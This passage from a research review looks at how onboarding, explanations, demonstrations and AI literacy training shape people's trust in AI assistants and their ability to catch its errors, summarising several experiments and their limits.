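In the first experiment, with 116 people after exclusions, each design had its intended effect. The gauge lowered people's expectations, the examples made them feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control. People who had seen the gauge still rated the assistant's accuracy at about 68%, compared with 79% among those who had not. A short demonstration beforehand may have influenced them more than the number on the gauge did.

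In the second experiment, people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions classified ten emails correctly, but one version's errors were mostly false alarms and the other's were mostly missed requests. Among users of the version that missed requests, those who had seen one of the three designs were more satisfied than those who had not (4.4 versus 3.9 out of 7) and more willing to use and recommend the assistant (5.2 versus 4.6). Among users of the other version, the designs made no significant difference. The designs did not improve how accurately people handled the emails.

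This fits expectation-disconfirmation theory, and it suggests that preparing people for failures could stop them from abandoning a useful but imperfect product. It does not show that they will know when to rely on it. After 20 emails, people rated the version that raised false alarms as 71% accurate and the version that missed requests as 58% accurate, although both were right half the time. They may have judged the assistant by how much work its errors caused, since they could ignore a false alarm but had to schedule the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request.

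The slider had the clearest effect on willingness to use the assistant, although its advantage over the other two designs was not significant. The researchers had fixed the assistant's verdicts in advance, so moving the slider apparently changed nothing. If so, the slider made people happier with the assistant without improving it or helping them use it more accurately.

### Explaining how a writing assistant works

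Pilots and other operators of dangerous machines learn how their equipment works so that they can notice when it goes wrong. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether learning how an AI writing assistant works also helps people supervise it. The 48 participants knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the software filters them and how the user's text affects them.

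Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. They could ask the assistant for suggestions at any time, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. People who had watched the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, but they accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The two groups asked for suggestions about equally often and accepted a similar share of them. Researchers who rated the letters found no significant difference in relevance, clarity or tone.

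Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much, and that those who had watched the longer video may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar. Viewers who learned that the software filters its suggestions may also have assumed that it removes mistakes. In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions, so knowing that the assistant made mistakes did not keep every error out of the letters.

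The result is a reason to doubt that explanations improve supervision, but only weak evidence that they harm it. Each group had 24 people, and the analysis of accepted errors was exploratory. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others, which could matter in a test of grammar. The researchers found no sign that native language changed the video's effect on accepted errors, but such a small study could easily miss a difference. Their pilot, with only eight people, had the opposite result. In the pilot, flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked, and 22% of those accepted by people who had not.

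The topics listed for the longer video did not include the assistant's weaknesses or how to catch its mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about onboarding that covers them. Explaining how models work may also help with some errors but not others, since the machine video that Chen and colleagues tested made people less willing to accept self-contradictory answers.

### AI literacy training

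AI literacy courses usually combine several kinds of lesson. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. It covered how language models work and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging requests and answers on subjects unrelated to the later test. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of the requests left out information the chatbot needed.

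| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete request | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete request | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete request | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted complete requests 23 percentage points more often than incomplete ones, compared with 12.5 points for the other pupils. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, so the workshop may not have made pupils better at telling the two kinds of request apart. There was much clearer evidence that workshop pupils asked more follow-up questions. The workshop group also got slightly higher marks on the problems.

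The study was not randomised; the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Twenty-seven workshop pupils missed the test and another 19 pupils did not finish all six problems, which left 116 in the analysis. The remaining workshop pupils may have been more diligent than average. The test also focused more on incomplete requests than on false answers, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources. The workshop may therefore have taught pupils to get better answers from a chatbot without making them much better at spotting false answers that are stated confidently.

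Tests of AI literacy are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models through role-play scored higher on a literacy scale than a comparison group (55.2 vs. 51.4). They did better on understanding AI concepts and working with data, but not significantly better on detecting AI. None of these scores measures discrimination. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

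Workplace training often teaches prompt engineering, the skill of writing better requests to an AI. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that tested such training on management consultants, using some tasks that suited the AI and others beyond its abilities. Any evaluation of workplace training needs both kinds of task, because the same course could help people get good work from an AI on tasks it can do and more polished wrong answers on the rest.

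### Choosing what to demonstrate

No experiment seems to have shown people either selected successes, a representative sample, or matched successes and failures from the same AI, and then recorded which answers they accepted. Anthis and colleagues varied how many failures people saw in ten attempts, but measured how much people would pay to use the tool. The driver-assistance experiment compared a live demonstration with a video and a booklet, not with a demonstration that included failures.

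Viewers can't tell how much a demonstration proves unless they know how the company chose its examples. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether an AI is right 95% of the time or 70% of the time, and sees five successes in a row. If the company chose the five attempts at random, the more accurate AI would have a 77% chance of getting them all right and the less accurate one a 17% chance, so the demonstration is fairly good evidence for the better AI. But if the company made 20 attempts and showed only five successes, either AI would almost certainly have produced enough successes to show. Even an AI that is right only 30% of the time would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least five times in 20 attempts.

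A long enough representative sample can teach people how often an AI fails, whereas matched successes and failures could teach them to recognise the difficult cases. If a company shows its AI reading a clear photograph correctly and a blurred one incorrectly, viewers may learn to be careful with blurred photographs. But they may also conclude that the AI is wrong half the time, so the company should state the real failure rate as well. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons did roughly this, combining examples with the AI's accuracy on each kind of item.

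### What onboarding costs

Kocielnik and colleagues remark that people are notorious for skipping long onboarding tutorials. Their designs held people's attention for about 15 seconds on average. Longer lessons may be worth the time if people use the system often. In the traffic-light experiment, people spent 5.9 seconds on each image after the lessons, compared with 7.8 without them. If that difference is real, someone who spent ten minutes on lessons would need to judge more than 300 images to recover the time, although they would also make fewer mistakes. Rules about one task would rarely be worth learning for someone who asks a chatbot a different kind of question every day.

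Lessons also go out of date. Suppose onboarding teaches people to ignore an AI on tax questions, because it gets 50% of them right and they get 70% right alone. If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 90%, people who follow the old rule will get 20 fewer questions right in every 100. They may never find out, because of the abstention trap. Cabrera and colleagues suggest retesting each new version and giving users updated descriptions. Rismani and colleagues favour short explanations tied to particular outputs over a single lesson at the start.

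Developers who know where an AI fails may still have reason to train its users. Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing one weakness can create another, and that the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find. Describing the weakness to users can help in the meantime, but the value of the descriptions depends on how long the weakness lasts.

Training can also make people reject right answers. Mishra and colleagues found that participants in the used-car experiment overrode about 31 of every 100 verdicts from an AI that was right 75% of the time. About 21 of those 31 verdicts were right and ten were wrong, so overriding left people with roughly 11 fewer right answers per 100 than if they had accepted every verdict. A course that taught them to be more critical, without helping them choose which verdicts to override, would probably have made this worse.
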